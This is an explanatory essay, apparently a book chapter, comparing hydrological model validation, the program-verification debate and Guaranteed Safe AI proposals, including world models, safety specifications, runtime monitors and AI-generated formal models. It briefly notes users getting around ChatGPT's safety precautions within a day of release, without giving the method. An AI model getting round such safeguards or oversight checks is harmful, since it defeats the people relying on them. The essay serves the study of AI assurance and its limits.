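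The hydrologist Vazken Andréassian reassessed the dispute in 2023, in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. He found Oreskes's proposal to speak of evaluation sensible but doubted that people would change their habits. He noted that French speakers have adopted *ordinateur* in place of "computer" but still say "sport" rather than the old French *desport*. He therefore kept "validation" and proposed his own definition, which begins by stating that model validation is possible and necessary.

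Most of Andréassian's definition is advice on how to judge a model. He says people should consider its objectives and its scale in space and time, and should test its predictions against measurements not used to calibrate it, if possible ones that require it to extrapolate. When they cannot assess a model in absolute terms, they can compare it with others. Like Caswell, he wants them to judge how well a model explains separately from how well it predicts.

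This is sensible advice, and Oreskes and colleagues could accept nearly all of it. But Andréassian, who had criticised Konikow and Bredehoeft for defining validation with the vague word "correct", also leaves open how good a model must be to count as valid. He comes closer to a usable rule when he quotes Refsgaard and Knudsen, who in 1996 called a model of one site validated if its accuracy in the test period was within acceptable limits. They added that a general modelling system could not be validated in this way.

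If a hydrologist's model of a desert aquifer predicts water levels to within 25 centimetres over a decade of data she didn't use to calibrate it, it makes no scientific difference whether she calls this validation, evaluation or history matching. But the word affects how the public understands the result, and on that point the critics have the better case. "Validated" needs a sentence of explanation to prevent misunderstanding, and she could use that sentence to report that the predictions were within 25 centimetres instead.

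Changing the vocabulary would not settle the disagreement about the repository. The town can rely on its model's record of predictions without asking whether the model gets the processes right, but the agency has no such record for the period that matters. It can use a model designed to overstate how fast the waste will travel, which Davis and colleagues thought might be enough for a regulator, but it has to understand the processes to know that the model does overstate the speed. Its case therefore depends on the model's scientific theory, the part that even Rykiel says nobody can validate.

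## What a safety proof shows when it rests on a world model

A waste agency that cannot test a forecast for 10,000 years might hope to prove it instead. Mathematicians can prove that a system stays within stated limits. If the limits concern events in the world, however, the proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to what it does. The reasoning then goes like this:

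1. Proof: everything that the model M allows satisfies the specification S, a precise statement of what counts as safe.
2. Coverage: M allows everything the world can do that matters to S.
3. Therefore, whatever the world does will satisfy S.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a computer can check every step of the proof. But coverage is a claim about the world, so people have to support it with measurements. The 1994 argument applies fully to that claim, because the world is open, several models can fit the same measurements, and agreement with measurements confirms a model without proving it true.

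Coverage is a weaker requirement than truth. M can be wrong about most things as long as it includes every way the world could violate S. If the proof then shows that M contains no violation, the world contains none either.

### A pumping rate that is safe in only one model

For example, suppose the town wants to pump water from the strip aquifer between the granite ridge and the river. It would pump at the ridge, where x = 0, and take Q cubic metres a day for each metre of the strip's width. Older wells along the strip reach down only to the level of the river, so the specification is that the head must not fall below zero anywhere.

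The flow past a point x is now the rain that soaks in between the ridge and x, minus what the town pumps out:

q(x) = R x − Q

Setting this equal to −T dh/dx, as before, and integrating back from the river gives

h(x) = (L − x) × [R (L + x) / 2 − Q] / T

The head is negative only where the square bracket is negative, and the bracket is smallest at the ridge. The head there is

h(0) = (R L² / 2 − Q L) / T

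So the heads stay at or above zero everywhere exactly when Q is at most RL/2. The proof is complete, but the limit on Q depends on the recharge, which differs by a factor of ten between models A and B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Head at the ridge without pumping | 13.7 m | 13.7 m |
| Highest safe pumping rate | 1.37 m² a day | 0.137 m² a day |
| Head at the ridge if Q = 1 m² a day | 3.7 m | −86.3 m |

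A pumping rate of 1 is provably safe in model A and provably unsafe in model B. In model B, the computed head falls so far below the river that the sand, 50 metres thick, would run dry before the head reached that level. Both proofs are correct, and both models match every head measured before pumping began.

After measuring one head, the hydrologist who compared these models with a third, C, gave them probabilities of 48.5, 48.5 and 3 percent. C has the same recharge as A, so pumping at a rate of 1 is safe in C too. Even if she had a flawless proof that this rate was safe in model A, the chance that it was actually safe would have been only 51.5 percent. The chance rose to almost 99 percent after she measured the flow into the river, although the proof had not changed.

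### Fetzer's attack on program verification

Computer scientists argued about the same gap before the hydrologists did. C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification, called programming an exact science. Rapaport's reading list *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) opens with his claim that people can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program, in any given environment, from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

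In 1960 a US warning system reported the moon as incoming missiles. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith asked what difference a proof of the system's correctness would have made. If the designers' model of the sky contained missiles but no moon, the program could have met its specification and still raised the alarm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Smith regarded programs as models of models, because they represent the designers' abstract model of the world.

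The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim in *Program verification* (1988), the article that Oreskes and colleagues cite. He argued that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures. A running program depends on a physical machine, and people can learn how a machine behaves only from experience. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". Oreskes and colleagues used the phrase "not even a theoretical possibility" in 1994 about showing that a model gets the actual processes right.

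In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since he cited no published claim of an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that he was attacking Hoare's account. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he had warned against pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

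Hoare's sentence does sound like the claim the ten said nobody had made. But he also wrote that, even with proofs that the program, compiler and hardware were correct, confidence would still depend on "the reliability of the electronics". The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", according to the blogger egdaylight.

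Other replies were calmer. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, summarises two of them:

- Bevier, Smith and Young argued that, at the level of logic gates, the difference between the physical device and its mathematical description is too small to matter. They saw verification as a physical science that makes highly accurate predictions.
- Dobson and Randell wrote that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly can "never be proven, only falsified". Bredehoeft and Konikow said much the same about groundwater models four years later.

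Barwise, a logician, treated verification as applied mathematics. A theorem is about a model, and it applies to the world only as far as the model fits, which usually nobody can prove. He called confusing the model with the world the Fallacy of Identification. He thought models of computers fit unusually well, because people build computers and understand them. But a program also has to suit its users and surroundings, and he called modeling the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with modeling those.

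The mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that Barwise had dropped the words "in any given environment" when quoting Hoare. Barwise admitted the omission but said the words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the actual surroundings or a mathematical model of them. He said that Fetzer's argument rules out a proof about the actual surroundings, but that a proof about a model is possible and is only as useful as the model's fit to those surroundings.

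Taken strictly, Fetzer's claim is false. In a mailing-list message titled *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) observes that if a specification is logically true, a one-step proof shows that any running program meets it. Similarly, every aquifer meets the specification that its hydraulic head is either below zero or not. But such specifications are always met only because they rule nothing out.

In a draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the example of a program that controls landings at an airport to explain how the specification matters. One kind of specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For example, the program may clear an airplane to land only after receiving a signal that the last one has left the runway. McCarthy called this kind illocutionary, a term philosophers use for what someone does in saying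 something, such as giving an order. Programmers can prove that the program meets such a specification from its text and the properties of the programming language.

The other specification is that the airplanes land safely. McCarthy called this kind perlocutionary, because it concerns the effect of the order rather than the order itself. Meeting it also requires working sensors, radio links and airplanes, obedient pilots, and no airplanes operating outside the system. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes. This did not trouble McCarthy, since the same is true of all applied mathematics.

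Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had written a letter against Fetzer in 1989, returned to the dispute in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He accepts that theorems about the real world are theorems about models of it. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Some people did think so, including McCarthy, who wrote in his draft that the goal of verification is to eliminate testing a program on cases.

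Experience has supported Paulson's view. He reports that the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions they have fully verified, still test it. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. He adds that the evidence suggests people do not find bugs in the verified code. So the proof is very valuable, and the remaining doubts are about its assumptions.

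### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose extending such proofs from programs to what AI systems do in the world. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for dangerous systems. As an example, they note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of the release.

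"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes how the AI affects the outside world, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

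Their definition also requires the world model to include all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. This makes the coverage claim a requirement. The verifier can produce a certificate for the proof, but no such certificate exists for coverage, so whether a system meets the definition is partly an empirical question.

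Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
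| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 4 seems to come closest to proving coverage, since physicists have excellent evidence for their laws within known limits. But Dalrymple and colleagues say in a note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation. Hydrologists are in the same position when they trust Darcy's law but doubt their values for conductivity. At level 5, a programmer might prove McCarthy's rule about inputs and outputs, but not that the airplanes land safely, because the pilots might ignore the tower.

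Coverage has already failed in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could still be sound, because they covered only the programs.

The paper gives three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the world model should include its own uncertainty. In the simplest case, someone proves that a system is safe for n steps, and the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least

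(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each day, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 96 percent over a year and 69 percent over ten years. Over the 10,000 years of a waste repository, that lower bound falls to practically zero. The formula shows how a guarantee weakens with time, but someone still has to estimate ε from evidence. It also suits errors that arise day by day better than errors present from the start, such as a wrong value for recharge.

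Another answer is that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if AI can do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is suggestive, but a model good enough for finding one plan that works may not be good enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every way things could go wrong. For example, Models A and B are equally good for planning a well halfway along the strip, but only one of them gives the right pumping limit.

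They also answer that the objection applies to any method of making AI safe, since every method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Like Sterman's objection to the 1994 paper, this reply is correct but limited. Explicit assumptions are a real advantage, because a hydrologist who reads that a proof assumes 100 millimetres of recharge a year knows what to measure. But the reply is a better argument for using world models than for using the word "guaranteed", which, like "validated", will lead many people to expect more than the evidence supports.

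### The objection that proofs are about symbols

Critics of these proposals object that people can prove things only about systems of symbols, and that an AI acting in the world is not such a system. They often cite the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the design of a landing computer with a verification tool that searches every state the design can reach. The check could rule out design errors for all permitted inputs, but not a short circuit or a defective transistor, and it did not cover the descent itself.

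About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

The example shows that a proof about software removes little of a mission's risk. It is weaker evidence that nobody could prove more, because the engineers were not trying to prove that the rover would land. They could have modeled the atmosphere and the spacecraft and proved that the rover would land safely in that model, but the proof would have been only as reliable as their knowledge of the Martian wind.

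The critics have a stronger case when the specification includes human health. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a cell chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take weeks to do its harm. A world model would not need to simulate every cell, because it can leave out details that do not affect the specification, as Zech and colleagues' model of the MADE site did. But Zech and colleagues could compare their result with a real plume, and nobody wants to run the equivalent test with a new virus.

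People are even harder to model. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that AI actions have unforeseen consequences in the social world as much as the physical one, so a world model meant to block harmful actions has to forecast what people will do. He also holds that any safety case needs a theory of the device, and that engineers must have validated that theory by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest allowing for a range of behaviours instead of predicting one.

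### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that a guarantee is relative to a model. Dalrymple and colleagues put this into their definition, and the critics' point about symbols is a harsher version of it. They disagree about whether anyone can make the world model good enough. No general argument can settle that, because the answer depends on the system and the specification. Better automated provers, which Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to supply, would make the proofs easier to produce, but someone would still have to measure the recharge.

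How much a world model has to cover depends on the specification. If a machine that makes DNA to order must never produce a sequence that could harm anyone, the world model has to cover human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more modest near-term goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The world model then has to cover little more than the machine itself and the ways someone might tamper with it, and engineers can test both.

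The modest specification also guarantees less. Biologists still have to decide which pathogens belong on the list, and they may miss one. Or a customer might order harmless-looking pieces of a listed virus and join them elsewhere. In either case, the machine would have met its specification and the proof would still be correct.

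## Ways to make a proof survive an imperfect world model

To find how much the town can safely pump from the strip aquifer, the hydrologist could prove that a pumping rate is safe in every model that fits the heads. She would not have to prove that model A is right, because the rate would be safe whichever of those models was right. Engineers have several other ways to protect a proof against errors in its world model. Each replaces the claim that the model is true with one that is easier to support.

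### Covering many models at once

A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues give a technical definition that includes probabilities. Without them, it comes to this:

if the world can go from x to y, the model can go from a(x) to a(y)

Here x and y are states of the world, and a(x) and a(y) are the model's coarser descriptions of them. This is a precise version of the coverage claim.

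The heads in the strip aquifer determine the ratio of recharge to transmissivity, so the hydrologist can keep that ratio fixed and prove a limit for a whole range of aquifers.

| Aquifers that the proof covers | Highest pumping rate proved safe |
|---|---|
| Model A only | 1.37 m² a day |
| Any transmissivity from 100 to 1,000 m² a day | 0.137 m² a day |
| Any transmissivity from 50 to 1,000 m² a day | 0.068 m² a day |
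| Recharge of 80 to 120 mm a year, from the river gauge | 1.10 m² a day |
| Any transmissivity from 100 to 1,000, and neighbours may pump any amount | None |

A limit of 0.137 is safe in both model A and model B, which fit the same data, so the proof no longer depends on choosing between them. Beven's method of keeping every acceptable parameter set has a similar aim. But if model A is right, the town gives up nine-tenths of the water it could safely pump. The town could recover most of that water by measuring the flow with an error of 20 percent, but not through any further proof.

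The limits of the range are still an empirical claim. If the true transmissivity is 50, pumping at 0.137 eventually lowers the head at the ridge from 13.7 metres above the river to 13.7 metres below it. Only two parameters vary within the range, so it also does not include an aquifer with a fault across the middle.

Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that their critics ask too much of a world model, because a proof needs the model to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model can accurately predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The defenders give the same answer to the objection that nobody can simulate a whole human body to find out whether a virus is dangerous. They say biologists could show that a virus cannot infect people just by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and modeling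 whether the pair could let the virus in. This test would err on the side of caution, so it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

The test would be far easier than simulating a body, but it could fail to cover every route into a cell. Influenza viruses, for example, attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that considered only pairs of proteins might miss this route. Biologists know about the sugars and could add them to the model, but they could not add a route that nobody has discovered.

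Some critics, including people who like formal methods, find it absurd that anyone could build useful over-approximations for open-ended settings. They ask what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. A modeler can always cover human behaviour by allowing people to do anything, but then the proof fails, as in the last row of the table. If the neighbours may pump as much as they like, no rate, including zero, is safe for the town.

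Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour, meaning that the world model contains a set of possible actions for each person, without probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification for all of them. The modeler still has to choose the set. For example, if the county limits the neighbours to a total of 0.05 at the ridge, the town can safely pump 0.087, but only if the neighbours obey the limit.

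The defenders concede that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but they consider it suitable for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. The critics still have a strong complaint that advocates cite well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but cite powerful general-purpose AI to argue that the world needs it.

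### Giving each model a probability

A proof that covers a whole range gives an unlikely model as much weight as a likely one. The hydrologist could instead give each model a probability and add up the probabilities of the models in which pumping is unsafe. Once she has measured the flow into the river, the total for a pumping rate of 1 is about 1 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to learn such probabilities from data. They note that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and say that Bayesian induction, which infers a probability for each candidate theory, solves this problem in principle. The exact calculation is usually too long for any computer, so they suggest approximations, such as keeping a large sample of theories and reweighting them as data arrive. With more computing power, the result should approach the exact answer.

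But even the exact answer depends on which theories are on the list. Suppose the hydrologist considers only models A and B, in which the river gains 32 and 3 litres a second along each kilometre, and thinks them equally likely. In fact the river gains 20. She takes ten readings, each with a standard error of 10 litres a second, and they average 20. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the readings shift the odds towards model A by a factor of

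exp(10 × [(20 − 3)² − (20 − 32)²] / (2 × 10²)) ≈ 1,400

She is now 99.9 percent sure that model A is right, and therefore that a pumping rate of 1 is safe. But the true recharge is about 63 millimetres a year, so the safe rate is at most 0.86. If the town pumps at a rate of 1, the head at the ridge eventually falls about 2 metres below the river.

More readings would make her even more confident, because Bayes' rule gives the most weight to whichever listed model is closest to the data, even when none is close. She could notice the mistake by checking the fit, since the average reading is almost four standard errors below model A's prediction. Allowing the recharge to take any value would then solve the problem in this case, but it would not help if the model lacked a process that has not yet affected the data, such as a river that will run dry once the town pumps more.

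Probabilities handle non-uniqueness well and express partial confirmation as a usable number, but they do not handle openness.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They want world models to also handle Knightian uncertainty, where people have no good basis for choosing a particular probability. One approach is to use a range of probabilities and guarantee only what holds in the worst case. For instance, if the hydrologist allowed a 20 to 30 percent chance that a basic concept was wrong, she could promise only that the chance of harm is below about 31 percent, although it is 1 percent under her own models. This promise is more honest, but too weak for most towns to consider it a guarantee.

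### Checking the model while the system runs

The town can also keep comparing the aquifer with the model after pumping starts, and stop pumping if the two disagree. Engineers call this runtime monitoring. With it, the proof requires the model to cover only what has happened so far, which the town can check with instruments, rather than everything the aquifer will ever do. The proof also requires that the town can respond in time when the aquifer departs from the model.

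Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to derive such a monitor by mathematical proof. Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the amount of water x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank is draining. If m is the highest safe amount, the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

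The model assumes that the amount of water then changes at exactly the rate f. Suppose the limit is 10 litres, the tank contains 9, and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The flow can then be at most 0.5 litres a second, so at most 1 litre enters before the next measurement. Since the tank starts within its limit and no step can take it past that limit, it never overflows in the model.

A real tank may have a sticky valve, and Mitsch and Platzer accept that "there will never quite be a perfect model" of a real system. Their method therefore looks for a test that two successive measurements pass only if the model could have produced the change between them. A program starts from the logical statement that some run of the model connects the two measurements, and simplifies it until only arithmetic is left. Whatever it cannot prove in advance becomes a check for the monitor. For the tank,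 the monitor checks that the flow was within its limits, that at most ε seconds have passed, that the tank never contained less than nothing, and that

new amount = old amount + flow × time

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of measurements passes, the tank is still safe at the latest measurement.

However, by the time a pair fails, the system may already be unsafe. Suppose the controller sets a flow of 0.5 litres a second, but the valve sticks and lets in 1.5. Two seconds later the tank contains 12 litres. The monitor detects that the model has failed, but the water is already over the limit.

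For this reason Mitsch and Platzer add two other monitors. One checks each command before it reaches the valves, and replaces any command that the model does not allow. The other, called a prediction monitor, assumes that the real flow may differ from the commanded flow by up to some amount δ. It checks whether the tank could then exceed its limit before the next measurement. In the simplest case, the highest flow the controller may choose becomes

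(m − x) / ε − δ

If δ is 0.2, the highest flow drops from 0.5 to 0.3 litres a second. That reduction would not have been enough for the stuck valve, which let in one litre a second too much. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. So someone has to justify δ with measurements, as the hydrologist has to justify her range of transmissivities.

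The fallback action can fail too, because it is safe in the verified model but the system uses it when the world has just departed from that model. For example, if the inlet valve is stuck, a command to close it will do nothing. A separate shut-off on the supply pipe would be better because it does not depend on the part that failed.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach to the program that runs on the machine, and tested the resulting controllers and monitors on ordinary robotics hardware. With this method, safety depends on how well the model matches the physical surroundings, and the monitors check that match as the robot runs.

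Monitoring suits the town well because aquifers react slowly. Suppose each square metre of ground gives up C = 0.2 cubic metres of water when the head falls by a metre. In the early years of pumping, the fall in the head at the ridge after t days is about

2Q √(t / (π T C))

At a pumping rate of 1, the head falls by 1.5 metres in the first year in model A and by 4.8 metres in model B, so a single well is enough to tell the models apart. Even in model B, the head takes about eight years to fall to the level of the river, so the town has plenty of time to stop pumping. If it does, the head at the ridge will recover whichever model is right.

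The waste agency is in a worse position. Its monitoring wells might show that waste is moving faster than the model predicted, but by then the waste is already in the groundwater, and the agency cannot simply stop it.

The monitor checks the condition that the guarantee depends on. So critics are a little unfair when they say that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone truly believed the guarantee. They are right, though, that a proof that needs a monitor is only one layer of protection.

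A system also has to determine how a mismatch affects safety. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) discusses a self-driving car that engineers have validated under particular conditions. If visibility gets worse, the car has to detect the change and work out how it affects safe driving. A model may have learned that poor visibility and collisions tend to occur together without representing how a change in visibility itself affects safety.

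### Choosing an easier problem

Engineers can also ask for a guarantee that covers a shorter time. In both model A and model B, pumping at a rate of 1 keeps the head at the ridge higher than the river for the first year, but a proof with no time limit could not cover both models at this rate. The town could prove the one-year guarantee, pump for a year, measure the fall in the head and then decide whether to continue. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI propose something similar for AI systems, which would shut down or switch to a safe mode at the end of each period unless someone had verified them again.

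The one-year proof still depends on the storage value. If the ground in model B releases only a tenth as much water, the head falls to the level of the river in less than ten months. A proof over a short period helps only when people can reverse the harm or see it coming. For example, proving that buried waste will not reach the river within a year is easy but does little to justify burying it.

Another option is to choose a system that people understand well. Dalrymple and colleagues put world models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, the top two levels of their scale, and give aircraft and self-driving car controllers as examples. They think hand-written models of human users, economies or ecosystems may not be accurate enough, so AI would have to write or learn them. Those models would usually be at level 2 or 3, or at level 4 if they passed further checks. An engineer can also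 mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

One suggestion for models based on the laws of physics is to require in the specification that the system never leave the conditions in which those laws are known to be accurate. The hydrologist's model assumes a fixed river level, which fails if the river runs dry, so the town could require that this never happen. The hydrologist would then have to prove that pumping never takes the aquifer outside the model's limits. This proof wouldn't be circular, because the model needs to be accurate only up to those limits.

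Software offers some of the best evidence that narrow proofs work. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Attackers can still exploit what the proof doesn't cover, but engineers know far more about a computer than about an aquifer.

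Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who led the programme at the time, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw much less value in paying a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme.

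Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million intended for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The initial focus is now cybersecurity, and she considers early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million in funding and is accepting applications for cybersecurity work. Its theory teams still aim to produce sound over-approximations of many kinds of system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

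Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can check much of what its world model has to cover. Ammann still hopes to reach harder subjects, including power grids, epidemics and the climate. But for scientific models with uncertain causes, she writes that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A proof of consistency shows that the parts of a model do not contradict one another. Oreskes and colleagues could accept such a proof, since it can be valid even if the model does not match the world.

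### World models that AI systems write or learn

Ammann expects AI agents to produce formal models and proofs far faster than people can, while people concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. People will then have to check whether a world model that runs is also faithful to the system it represents.

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how large the difference can be in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They asked five language models to turn written descriptions into formal models that specify the people or machines involved, their possible actions and the results. The researchers had written their own reference models for nine simple games. Each language model tried each of these games three times, producing 135 formal models in all.

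Of these, 134 passed the mechanical checks, such as whether the probabilities added up to one. Only 28 matched the reference exactly. The valid models had an average F1 score of 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match. This score combines how much of the reference structure a model reproduces with how much of the model's structure the reference supports.

In the games, the language models mostly added structure. All 27 models from Claude Opus 5 were valid, but for one game it added bids that the instructions had excluded, producing a model with 101 states. An over-approximation can safely include extra things the world might do, but not extra actions for the AI or its operators, because a proof could then depend on an escape route that does not exist.

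Omissions are more dangerous for a safety proof. If a world model leaves out someone a decision affects, a proof based on that model doesn't protect that person. Omissions were also the main problem in open-ended situations, such as those involving scarce resources or people with competing interests, where four of the five language models reproduced only 21 to 38 percent of the structure the researchers expected.

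The way a situation is described can also change the model. In another set of scenarios, naming the country changed the structure that most of the language models produced. Scores on an automatic content checklist hardly changed, so a reviewer who used only the checklist would have missed the difference.

The low number of exact matches probably overstates the problem. People can reasonably model the same situation in different ways, and the score penalises a model that only divides the same events into finer steps. The benchmark is also small. The researchers turned off the language models' reasoning for the games, so the language models might do better with it on.

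*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model learned by a neural network is safe. One reason is that a planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model scores 1,000 plans correctly except for ten dangerous ones, which it mistakenly scores highest. The model is right 99 percent of the time, but a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan will always pick a dangerous one.

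An engineer could ask several AI systems to each write the world model independently, and require the proof to hold in every version, much as the hydrologist did with her range of aquifers. This would catch many individual mistakes. But systems trained on much the same text may leave out the same things, so a plan could be safe in every version and still cause harm in the world.
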